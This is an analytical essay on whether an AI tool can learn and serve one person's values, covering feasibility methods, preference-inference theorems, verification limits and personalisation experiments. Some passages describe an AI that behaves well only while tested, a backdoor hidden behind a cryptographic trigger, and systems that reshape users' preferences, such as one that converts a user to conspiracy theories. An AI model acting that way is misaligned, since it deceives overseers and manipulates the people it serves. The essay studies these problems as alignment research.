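Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed a method he calls exploratory engineering to show that some machines are possible before anyone can make them. The designer uses only well-established science to work out what a machine could do if the tools to make it existed. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his example of early rocketry. At the beginning of the twentieth century, nobody had the engineering skill or metalworking techniques to build a large rocket, but the physics of rocket propulsion was well understood.

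A simple version of the calculation uses the rocket equation, which the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the speed the rocket gains, $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the rocket's mass before and after it burns its fuel. Suppose the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second and the rocket has three stages, each of which burns 70% of the rocket's mass at the moment that stage ignites. Each stage then adds $3 \ln(1/0.3) \approx 3.6$ kilometres per second, so the three add 10.8. Getting into orbit takes about 9.4, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance, so the design works with about 1.4 kilometres per second to spare.

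The designer needs the spare capacity because she can't test anything. She makes up for this with wide safety margins, assuming weaker materials and worse fuel than she expects the eventual builders to have. People with the right tools could therefore build a rocket at least as good as her design, and perhaps a much better one.

Showing that a tool is physically possible doesn't show when anyone will build it. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaving aside what people will choose to do. LessWrong's *exploratory engineering* (2010) contrasts ordinary design, which leads to a product, with exploratory design, which leads only to an understanding of what future manufacturers could make. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* distinguishes a design that breaks no known law of physics or chemistry from one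 that engineers could build with foreseeable extensions of current technology. Tsiolkovsky's rockets met the first, easier standard decades before anyone could build one.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that people who see no point in designing a machine nobody can build yet are treating technology as if it arrived on a fixed schedule, whatever anyone does. Gilabert makes a similar argument in political philosophy. In *Justice and Feasibility*, he argues that people can have a duty to expand what they are able to achieve, so "we can't do it yet" doesn't always settle what they should do now.

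Exploratory engineering works for some parts of an ideal tool. Suppose the tool has to store a recording of everything a person hears and says, sixteen hours a day for eighty years. Compressed speech takes up about 2 kilobytes per second, which makes 115 megabytes a day and about 3.4 terabytes in a lifetime. This fits on one ordinary hard drive. Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, storage won't prevent anyone from building the tool.

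The rocket designer could rely on an established theory of how exhaust pushes a rocket, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of how to infer a person's values from 3.4 terabytes of her conversation. A designer who can't find a workable design for the tool therefore hasn't shown that none exists, because the science needed to find one may not be established yet.

### Listing what is missing

Another method is to break the tool down into the capabilities it needs and examine each one separately. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom did this in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) for an emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain does. They identified three main capabilities: scanning the brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. They then divided these into smaller tasks and assessed what existing technology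 could do about each one.

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, so they also set out a series of levels and estimated the computing power each would require. A model of neurons sending signals to each other might need about $10^{18}$ calculations per second, while a model that also includes the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts might need $10^{22}$, ten thousand times as many. A reader who disagrees with them about the brain can use the estimate for a different level.

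A list like this shows where the gaps are and which of them researchers know how to work on. It can't show that nothing is missing from it or that the parts will work together once they exist. Estimating when the tool could be built also requires assumptions about how fast each part will improve.

The five requirements can serve as such a list for the ideal tool. For learning, acting and showing, engineers can build on existing questionnaires, AI agents and memories that people can read. They have much less to build on for settling which version of a person's values counts. Sandberg and Bostrom could describe fairly precisely what a good enough brain scanner would do, but nobody can yet describe as precisely how a tool should choose between Sunday's wish and Thursday's. Following changes without steering them is almost as hard to specify, because any conversation might change someone's mind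 a little.

If we could put a probability on each requirement, given that the tool meets the earlier ones, we could multiply them:

$$P(\text{all five}) = P(R_1) \times P(R_2 \mid R_1) \times \dots \times P(R_5 \mid R_1, \dots, R_4)$$

If each of the five probabilities is 0.8, their product is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. If each is 0.95, the product is 0.77, and to reach 0.9 each would have to be about 0.98. These numbers are only illustrations, and they mean nothing until someone specifies how well the tool must perform. A probability of 0.8 might be far too high if the tool must learn a woman's values without a single error, and too low if it only has to learn them about as well as her sister has.

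### When multiplying goes wrong

People can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages, because they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One example he gives is from August 2015, when Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. An even chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. Similarly, if someone split each of the five requirements in two and gave each half a probability of 0.8, the estimated probability would fall from 0.33 to 0.11 without any change to the tool.

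People also forget that stages can be correlated. Suppose that all five requirements depend partly on one underlying problem, such as how to tell a considered wish from a passing one, and that there is an even chance that researchers solve it. If they do, the tool has a 98% chance of meeting each requirement, and if they don't, a 62% chance. Taken alone, each requirement still has an 80% chance. But the probability of meeting all five is

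$$0.5 \times 0.98^5 + 0.5 \times 0.62^5 \approx 0.50$$

The multiplication rule is valid, but it is a mistake to use 0.8 for every requirement. Each requirement the tool meets makes it more likely that researchers have solved the underlying problem, so the conditional probabilities rise, and the fifth requirement has a 93% chance once the tool meets the other four. The mistake would matter to the manager, because abolishing the meeting loses her just under an hour of staff time a month at a probability of 0.33 but saves her about 25 hours at 0.50.

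The calculation also leaves out other ways of reaching the same result when a stage can be bypassed. The ideal tool must meet all five requirements by definition, but there may be several ways to meet one of them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a tool could learn the nurse's values from recordings and, independently, a 50% chance that it could learn them by asking her questions. The chance that at least one of these works is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$, so an estimate based only on the recordings would be much too low.

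Judging a tool by the five requirements can also overstate its feasibility. They don't cover what the tool costs, whether the law allows it, or whether people would agree to use it, and any of these could keep a tool that meets all five out of the hospital.

### "Nobody has built it, so it isn't feasible"

Recent progress in AI is a good reason to distrust this argument. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new version of Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of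 50. The corrections may explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it. Someone who concluded in July 2025 that such a score wasn't feasible, because no system had come close, would have been proved wrong within fourteen months.

Still, the fact that nobody has built something can be evidence that it isn't feasible. How strong that evidence is depends on how hard people have tried. Suppose the manager starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the tool is feasible. If it is, and past attempts had only a 10% chance of producing it by now, their failure barely changes her estimate:

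$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5} \approx 0.47$$

If they had a 90% chance, her estimate should fall to 0.09. Inventors spent centuries trying to build perpetual-motion machines, so their failure is strong evidence that such machines are impossible. Research on personalised alignment is only a few years old, so the absence of an ideal tool is much weaker evidence that one can't be built.

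It would also be a mistake to conclude from FrontierMath that an ideal tool is on its way. Its problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so engineers can easily measure progress. They can also speed it up by training a system on many similar problems and rewarding each correct answer. Nobody has an answer key for what a nurse values. She can say whether she likes a letter the tool drafted, but she may like it because it flatters her.

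Progress in mathematics may still help with the parts of the job that, like mathematics, have checkable answers. For example, a tool that reasons better should be less likely to miss a clause about weekend duty in a contract. But better reasoning alone probably wouldn't provide a rule for handling conflicting wishes, and a more capable system might even be able to change the nurse's mind more easily without her noticing.

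The newer evidence on matching people's values is mixed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results suggest that measuring values can help engineers improve the match, but that more information doesn't automatically help. Their experiments tested answers to questions, which is very different from acting on someone's behalf for years. A mathematics score is therefore unlikely to provide a useful estimate of the probability that the ideal tool can be built.

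### Questions to ask about a proposal

Readers can use these methods to question a proposal that relies on an unbuilt tool, such as the manager's plan to abolish the meeting.

1. **Does the tool break a law of logic or nature?** This is the test for hard constraints. A tool that settles the rota passes, but one that gives all ten nurses Christmas night off while four of them work does not.
2. **Who would build it, by when, and would people keep using it?** Lawford-Smith's graded test needs a particular agent and an outcome that lasts. The manager has to name a supplier who can deliver before next month's meeting, and find out whether the nurses would leave the tools switched on.
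3. **Will anyone try?** Brennan and Southwood's account tells her how likely a serious attempt is to succeed. She has to find out separately whether a company intends to make one.
4. **Which parts could an engineer design today from established science, with a wide margin?** Exploratory engineering can reassure her about storing the nurses' conversations. It can't yet reassure her about interpreting them.
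5. **What is missing, and how would we know if somebody had supplied it?** This is the question behind Sandberg and Bostrom's list. If the supplier can't describe a test that the tool would fail by obeying the wrong version of a nurse, the supplier probably doesn't know how to build a tool that passes it.
6. **Where do the probabilities come from?** If the supplier multiplies, each number should take account of the earlier successes, and somebody should look for other routes and for missing stages.
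7. **What have people already tried, and did their task have an answer key?** A supplier who points to record scores in mathematics should also have results from nurses, preferably including some who changed their minds.

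## Whether a person's values give the tool a definite and checkable target

A supplier can test a tool against the nurse's values only if there is a fact about what she values and somebody can check whether the tool matches it. Philosophers and AI researchers have raised doubts about both conditions. Some of the obstacles they describe are technical, and no better method could remove others. Many are questions about what the tool is supposed to match, and these are settled once somebody picks a definition, even if other people would have picked a different one.

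### One person with conflicting motives

Suppose the manager asks the nurse to work a double shift on Saturday. The nurse wants the money and doesn't want to let her colleagues down, but she is exhausted. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on AI alignment, models a person as parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, together with a mechanism that turns the parts' wishes into actions. It criticises many alignment researchers for ignoring the conflict between the parts, or for assuming that an aligned AI will somehow know how to handle it.

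What a person wants depends on how her motives combine. Suppose she is offered a shift at work, and money counts 2 in favour of accepting, loyalty 1 in favour and tiredness 5 against. If each motive counts equally, she accepts, because two are in favour and one is against. If their strengths are added, the total is 2 + 1 − 5 = −2, so she refuses. In practice she may use neither rule and simply agree to whatever people ask her face to face.

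A tool could aim to match whatever her own mechanism produces, but a capable tool might then change the mechanism. In the essay's example, someone asks an AI assistant to help them be more productive at work. The AI works out that the person would focus more on work if they stopped caring about friends, family, sports and art. It may understand that the person doesn't really want this, but it does what they asked.

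The tool could instead serve the person's parts directly, by finding a better compromise between them than the person would. In the essay's example, someone wants help choosing a holiday with their partner. After simulating years of this person's inner dialogue, the AI concludes that the person would rather break up, so it books a horrible holiday to provoke a fight. The AI may be right about what the parts want, but it has overridden the way this person makes decisions.

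A tool could also learn a model of the whole person, conflicts included, and then let the model think for longer. But the extra thinking may benefit some motives more than others. The essay mentions a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several players with different beliefs. If the machine's policy can't be made better for one player without being made worse for another, the machine tends over time to favour the player whose beliefs best predict what it observes. The essay calls this a somewhat cruel way to treat the parts of a person. For example, a nurse's anxiety about walking home at night may lead to poor predictions about crime, so the tool could come to give less weight to her wish to feel safe, even though she still has that wish.

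A tool can't follow both the vote and the sum when they disagree, but it can follow either one, so the designer mainly has to choose a definition. The designer could leave that choice to the nurse, although her motives might conflict over it too.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Even someone with no inner conflict may not have a ready-made list of preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values. A preference alone doesn't include the reason for it. Suppose a tool has recorded only that the nurse prefers her ward to the outpatient clinic, and the hospital then moves the ward across the city. The tool can't predict whether she would still prefer the ward without a record of whether her reason was her colleagues or the short commute.

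Engineers usually represent preferences with a utility function, which gives each option a number and so assumes that a person can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people always can. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. Someone might think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good.

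A small improvement to one option shows the difference. Suppose the nurse can't choose between her ward and a teaching post, and the college then raises its offer by £50 a year. If she had valued the jobs equally, the £50 should settle it, because

$$u(\text{teaching}) = u(\text{ward}) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{teaching} + £50) > u(\text{ward})$$

as long as she would rather have £50 than not. If she still can't choose, no utility function describes her.

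Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The nurse evaluates each job by several values, such as security and helpfulness, weighs these values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The weighing may leave some options unranked. A tool built on this model could then tell her that she faces a hard choice instead of inventing a ranking for her. They also argue that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of its user's preferences. This may well be wiser, but it replaces the target instead of making it more definite.

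If people construct preferences as they go, they should sometimes answer differently when someone asks again. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that they do. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, then argued for one of the answers, and some participants changed their minds. Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig found in 1983 that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. These studies show that answers can shift for trivial reasons, but they don't measure how often a particular nurse would reverse a particular moral judgement.

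Even a little inconsistency in a person's answers limits how closely a tool can match them in a test. Suppose the nurse gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no moral question nine times out of ten, independently each time. Two of her answers then agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A tool that repeats her answers from Monday will match her on Tuesday 82% of the time, while one that always gives her usual answer will match her 90% of the time. No tool can do better on average unless it can predict when she will depart from her usual answer. A supplier who reports 100% agreement has therefore probably tested the tool on answers it had already seen.

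Engineers can deal with part of this by asking several times, varying the order of the questions and recording gaps in her ranking. But if she has no ranking, better measurement won't find one. The tool can then be perfect only if its makers define "she hasn't decided" as a correct answer.

### The same behaviour from opposite values

A tool might avoid the effects of questions by only watching what the nurse does. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that her behaviour alone isn't enough to determine her values, even if the tool knows what she would do in every possible situation.

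They divide a person into two components. The reward function $R$ records how much she values each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns these values into behaviour, and includes all her biases and mistakes. The tool sees only her policy $\pi$, meaning what she does in each situation, and has to find a pair that produces it:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose the hospital offers the nurse an extra shift every Tuesday and another every Sunday. She always accepts the Tuesday shift and declines the Sunday one. At least three explanations fit her choices.

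| | Accept Tuesday | Decline Tuesday | Accept Sunday | Decline Sunday | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational nurse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest value |
| Anti-rational nurse | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest value |
| Indifferent nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit, whatever the values |

All three predict the same behaviour, so another hundred weeks of observation wouldn't distinguish them. But a tool that acts for her should copy her choices if she is rational and reverse them if she is anti-rational. If she is indifferent, she won't care what it does. If she is rational but the tool takes her for anti-rational, it will accept on Sundays and decline on Tuesdays, and she will get 0 a week instead of 2, the worst possible result.

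The same problem arises whatever values somebody attributes to her, because there is a planner that produces her actual behaviour regardless of those values.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose between the rational, anti-rational and indifferent ones, even though it's natural to reply that nobody is anti-rational. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose a program that reproduces everything the nurse does is a million lines long. The rational explanation needs only a few extra lines, which give a value of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and then pick the highest value. The anti-rational explanation adds two minus signs to this, and the indifferent one adds almost nothing to the original program.

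A realistic explanation is probably longer. She might value sleep but underestimate how tired she will be, in which case the program also has to specify how large this bias is and when it applies. Even if somebody found the realistic explanation, reversing both the values and the planner would produce another of about the same length, in which she wants the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three odd explanations are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language, although they admit that "reasonable" has no settled definition. They argue, but do not prove, that the realistic explanation is longer. The mirror-image explanation is a problem whether or not the realistic one is longer.

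The theorem also applies if the tool asks the nurse what she wants, because her answer is behaviour too. An anti-rational nurse might insist that she loves working on Tuesdays even if she hates it. The tool has to assume that she usually tells the truth about herself, which Armstrong and Mindermann would call a normative assumption. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and they must share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody wants.

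The most common assumption in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often than worse ones. The usual formula for the probability of a choice $c$ is

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

where $U$ is utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. If declining on Sunday is worth 2 more to her than accepting, and $\beta$ is 1, she declines with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$. Assuming that $\beta$ is positive rules out the anti-rational nurse immediately. An indifferent nurse would choose at random, so a few months of identical choices rule her out too. But the assumption gives the wrong answer if she keeps making the same mistake. If she agrees to night shifts because she always underestimates how tired she will be, the tool concludes that she doesn't mind being tired.

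Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people sensibly use their limited time and attention. This allows for mistakes and gives more weight to decisions someone has thought about for longer. It would probably favour the nurse's Sunday instruction about resignation letters over the one she gives on Thursday after a night shift. They claim only that the assumption may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It can also go wrong, for example when someone has spent weeks thinking up justifications for a spiteful decision.

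Another option is to look at how someone thinks. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may love him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, we would know which explanation is right. But if Alice is human, we would first have to interpret her brain signals, which also requires assumptions.

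The deep obstacle for a tool that relies on behaviour alone is that the nurse's behaviour doesn't determine her values. Once its makers have chosen an assumption that connects the two, they still have to estimate her values accurately, which is a more ordinary technical problem.

### The present self and the improved self

Discounting hasty decisions is a small step towards serving an improved version of the nurse. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a much larger step for humanity as a whole, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, he proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act on those wishes where they agree. A tool that did this for one person would still have to reconcile her improved wishes with each other, though not with anyone else's.

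Suppose the tool simulates the nurse learning everything relevant to her career. The result might depend on the order in which she learns it. If she hears first about the patients who depend on her, she may become so devoted to them that the pension figures hardly matter. If she sees the figures first, she may decide that staying on the ward isn't worth it. We could ask which kind of person she wants to be, but *The self-unalignment problem* warns that this only moves the conflict up a level, because several combinations of wishes and wishes about wishes may be stable. An ambitious nurse may want to stay ambitious and a contented one to stay contented. The essay describes extrapolated volition as "barking up the right tree" but still far from anything an engineer could implement.

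Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, considers a more modest design. His personalised adviser models both the user's present self and their aspirational self, the person they would like to be, and gives the advice most likely to bring the two closer together. In his example, a user asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. If the user aspires to be both a vegetarian and a gracious guest, comparing the two models gives no clear answer. Lang accepts that people's ideas of who they want to be are often incomplete, romanticised or contradictory, and that these ideas change.

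This leads to what he calls the Anchoring Problem. Suppose the nurse sets up her adviser at thirty, when she wants to run the ward. At thirty-three, after a terrible month, she says she would rather teach part-time. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps pushing her towards management courses. One that "chases the horizon" immediately starts recommending teaching, and may switch back after a good month. Neither is much use to her, because neither can tell whether she has changed her mind or is only exhausted.

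Lang thinks the adviser should find out by reasoning with her. It would remind her of her earlier commitments, ask what has changed, and point out where her behaviour doesn't fit her stated aims. It would accept a radical change only for a radical reason, such as an experience that transformed her. This is probably better than either extreme, and it leaves the decision with her. But Lang also says that solving the problem requires a robust theory of how values change, reliable ways to tell a lapse from a real revision, and an adviser competent across the whole of philosophy. These conditions are demanding. An adviser that questions every change of mind may also discourage good ones.

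Telling exhaustion from a change of mind is a technical problem. But the tool's makers or the nurse will have to decide whether her well-rested self at thirty-three can overrule the plans she made at thirty, because that is not a technical question. Extrapolated volition may also have a deep limit, since there is no single result for even a perfect tool to find if her reflection could end in two different places.

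### A tool that succeeds by changing what its user wants

An adviser that talks to the nurse about her plans may also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems whose actions can change the preferences people use to judge those actions.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, and scores his first exposure at −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later exposure at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0, and that the AI maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time. Over $H$ steps, constant exposure earns

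$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

This is a loss over one step, break-even over two, and a gain of 800 over ten, so the AI converts Bob. He ends up satisfied, and his scores are sincere. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have a similar objective.

Judging everything by Bob's original tastes would prevent this. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the tool learns his tastes, the tool will keep him one, even if he later starts to have doubts. Following original tastes can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A tool that follows his original tastes makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he scores every step at −10.

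Making the tool short-sighted doesn't reliably help either. A tool that considers only the next step won't convert Bob, because doing so has an initial downside. But it may choose clickbait, which gets attention now and loses the user's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a very cautious rule, under which the tool may act only if every version of the person that could result would consider the outcome at least as good as having no tool. This rule protects Bob, because his original self objects to the exposure. It would also block a lot of help, including some from tutors and therapists, whose job is partly to change people. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment in all, and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

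The numbers alone don't make converting Bob wrong, however obvious that judgement may seem. Suppose a tool keeps encouraging a lonely nurse to go to choir practice. She scores the first evening at −100 and, once she has made friends, every later evening at +100. The arithmetic is the same as Bob's, but most people would say the tool had helped her. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

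A tool that both versions of Bob consider best is impossible in the deep sense, because one wants constant exposure and the other wants none. Somebody therefore has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. That would still leave a technical problem. It's hard to measure how much of the nurse's new fondness for ward work came from the tool, because nobody can observe how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose preferences change without any theory of how to do it.

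### Proving that the tool works

If the designers settle all these questions, they should write down exactly what the tool has to do before they see the results. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that people who decide what they intended only after something goes wrong can call almost any harm misalignment. For example, if the tool recommends a new hospital to the nurse and the hospital closes a year later, the closure alone doesn't show that the tool misjudged what the nurse wanted.

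Could anyone then prove that the tool will always do what the designers wrote down? Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no general procedure can do this while having all three of the following properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Generality:** it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers all possible inputs.
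- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

A method of checking can achieve any two of soundness, generality and speed. A procedure that checks everything is sound and general but too slow, and one that checks a limited range of inputs can be sound and fast. A score from a reward model is fast and applies to any system, but it will sometimes pass a bad one.

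If each input to the tool consists of $n$ yes-or-no facts, testing every input takes $2^n$ tests. With 300 facts, this is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods can skip many of these tests, but for neural networks the general problem is NP-hard. A fast method that always worked would therefore also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

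Programs with unlimited memory are harder to check. For any program, one could build an assistant that behaves perfectly while the program runs but sends the nurse's resignation letter if the program ever stops. Certifying that assistant would require proving that the program never stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can settle this question for every program, however much computing power it has. Real tools have limited memory and numerical precision, so this result doesn't strictly apply to them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) likewise concludes that safety properties of a fixed, finite structure are decidable but can take far too long to check.

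Two other papers reach similar conclusions with different arguments. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) considers a checker that certifies that an AI's behaviour complies with a policy by finding a proof in some fixed formal system. Some compliant behaviour will be too complex for the checker to certify. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes an AI with a hidden trigger protected by cryptography. Finding the trigger is as hard as breaking the cryptography, and any efficient alignment method that preserves the AI's capabilities can leave the trigger in place.

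These worst-case results show that every fast general method fails on some systems, but not that it fails on most systems or on the one the hospital wants to buy. Drawing up a nurses' rota is also NP-hard in general, yet ward managers do it every month, because ten nurses' wishes rarely form a really difficult pattern. A system contains the cryptographic trigger only if somebody has put it there. Despite his paper's title, Großmann accepts that the hardness results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

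A designer can also pick a task that is easy to check. Suppose the tool can write to the hospital's personnel office only through a small separate program, which sends nothing until the nurse has approved the message on two different days. This program has few possible states, so an engineer can check them all. It will hold back Thursday morning's resignation letter even if the language model behind the tool has completely misunderstood her. The guarantee covers only this rule and depends on the tool having no other way to send a message. *The Alignment Trap* also lists limits on what a system can do as one way to keep verification feasible.

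Checking even a very small neural network can be hard. Agarwal trained one with two inputs and 32 hidden units to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A sound, fast method then calculated the range of outputs the network could produce. It certified up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive at 64%. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was above 0.0002. The network got about 95% of a grid of test points right, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere in the region, in which case the method was correct not to certify the whole region.

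Tests can support a statistical claim about a tool's safety even when nobody can prove that it is safe. If the tool passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its makers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 tests, that bound is 0.1%. A tool with that failure rate that makes 50 decisions a day for the nurse would go wrong about once every 20 days. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the decisions the tool will face and that somebody can recognise a failure, which depends on the earlier choices about what counts as matching her values.

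Some differences between tools don't show up in tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a hypothesis about a system's alignment verifiable only if no other hypothesis predicts the same test results. A tool that always serves the nurse could pass exactly the same tests as one that serves her only while somebody is testing it. She can't infer the tool's aims from its behaviour alone, just as the tool can't infer her values from her behaviour alone, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Looking inside the tool might help, if researchers can interpret what they find.

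Agarwal recommends that anyone who claims a system is safe state which of the three properties they have given up, what the remaining guarantee covers, and what it leaves out. A fast, infallible certificate for every possible tool is impossible in the deep sense if, as is usually believed, NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. How much engineers can certify about one tool with narrow duties is a technical question, and the amount will probably grow as their methods improve.

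## How closely current systems match an individual's values

The impossibility proofs limit what anyone can guarantee about every possible tool, but researchers can still measure how well a particular system serves particular people. Most experiments test what a system has learned about someone, while fewer test how it acts on her behalf or whether it changes her.

### Advice that fits a value profile

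Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested how well a language model's advice can reflect one person's values. They used questionnaire answers from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans to pick 152 people whose value profiles were as different as possible. A language model wrote 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict, each ending with a request for advice. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, a quarter of the requests for personal advice contained such a conflict.

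A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each reply expressed each value that the dilemma raised. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then compared the order of these ratings with the order of the person's own priorities. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ values without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a value's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the nurse ranks four values as caring, security, independence and achievement, and the reply puts them in the order security, caring, achievement, independence. Every value is one place out, so the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

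The best of the eight conditions averaged slightly less than this:

| What the system used | Rank correlation | Logic score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Complete value profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Only the relevant values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 |
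| Steering and relevant values in the prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Adapters and relevant values in the prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

The improvement from 0.13 to 0.52 is large, but it comes from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found the same pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger but still lightweight model. They could only change its prompt, and the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.35. Neither result shows how well the strongest current models would do.

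Another model, GPT-4o-mini, did most of the scoring. To check its scores, Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate the values expressed in replies from the unpersonalised model and from the method that puts only the relevant values in the prompt. The average rating for the values the system was trying to express rose from 4.44 without personalisation to 4.62 with it on the six-point scale, a gain of 0.19 before rounding. The unpersonalised replies already expressed these values fairly strongly, but the gain still covers only about 12% of the distance to the top of the scale. The raters didn't see replies from the best method, which might have shown a larger gain. Their ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4o-mini's, at 0.48.

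Stronger personalisation also seemed to make the reasoning worse. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the unpersonalised replies 4.00 for logic and the best method's replies 3.41. Human readers' scores fell less, from 4.10 to 3.88. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o's lower score partly reflects a bias against some of the values expressed.

The system did worst with people who care most about self-enhancement (power, status, achievement and wealth). When Poole and Jahanbakhsh grouped people by their top value, the best method's correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, and the self-enhancement groups were near the bottom. They think this is because developers have trained models to be cautious and considerate. If so, a nurse who most wants to look after people would get advice that fits their values better than a colleague who most wants to run the hospital, even if both filled in the same questionnaire.

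### Simulating a particular person

A reply can express someone's values without matching what they would decide. Other researchers have tried to predict people's actual answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer survey questions as that person would.

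Their 2024 result became well known as 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this doesn't mean 85% of the simulated answers were right. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers asked them the same questions again two weeks later and divided:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers the simulation gets right}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats}}$$

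If the nurse repeats 80 of her 100 answers and the simulation gets 68 right, its normalised accuracy is 68/80 = 85%.

This correction is reasonable, since a simulation can't be expected to predict answers that the nurse gives almost at random. But a simulation can score 100% or more and still get answers wrong. In the earlier example, the nurse repeated herself 82% of the time and the best tool matched her 90% of the time, which is a normalised accuracy of 110%.

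The ratio also makes weak methods look good. A revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, includes enough detail to show this. The second column below divides each accuracy by 79.5%, the share of answers that people repeated. The third shows how much of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency each method closes.

| Method | Accuracy | Normalised | Distance covered |
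|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
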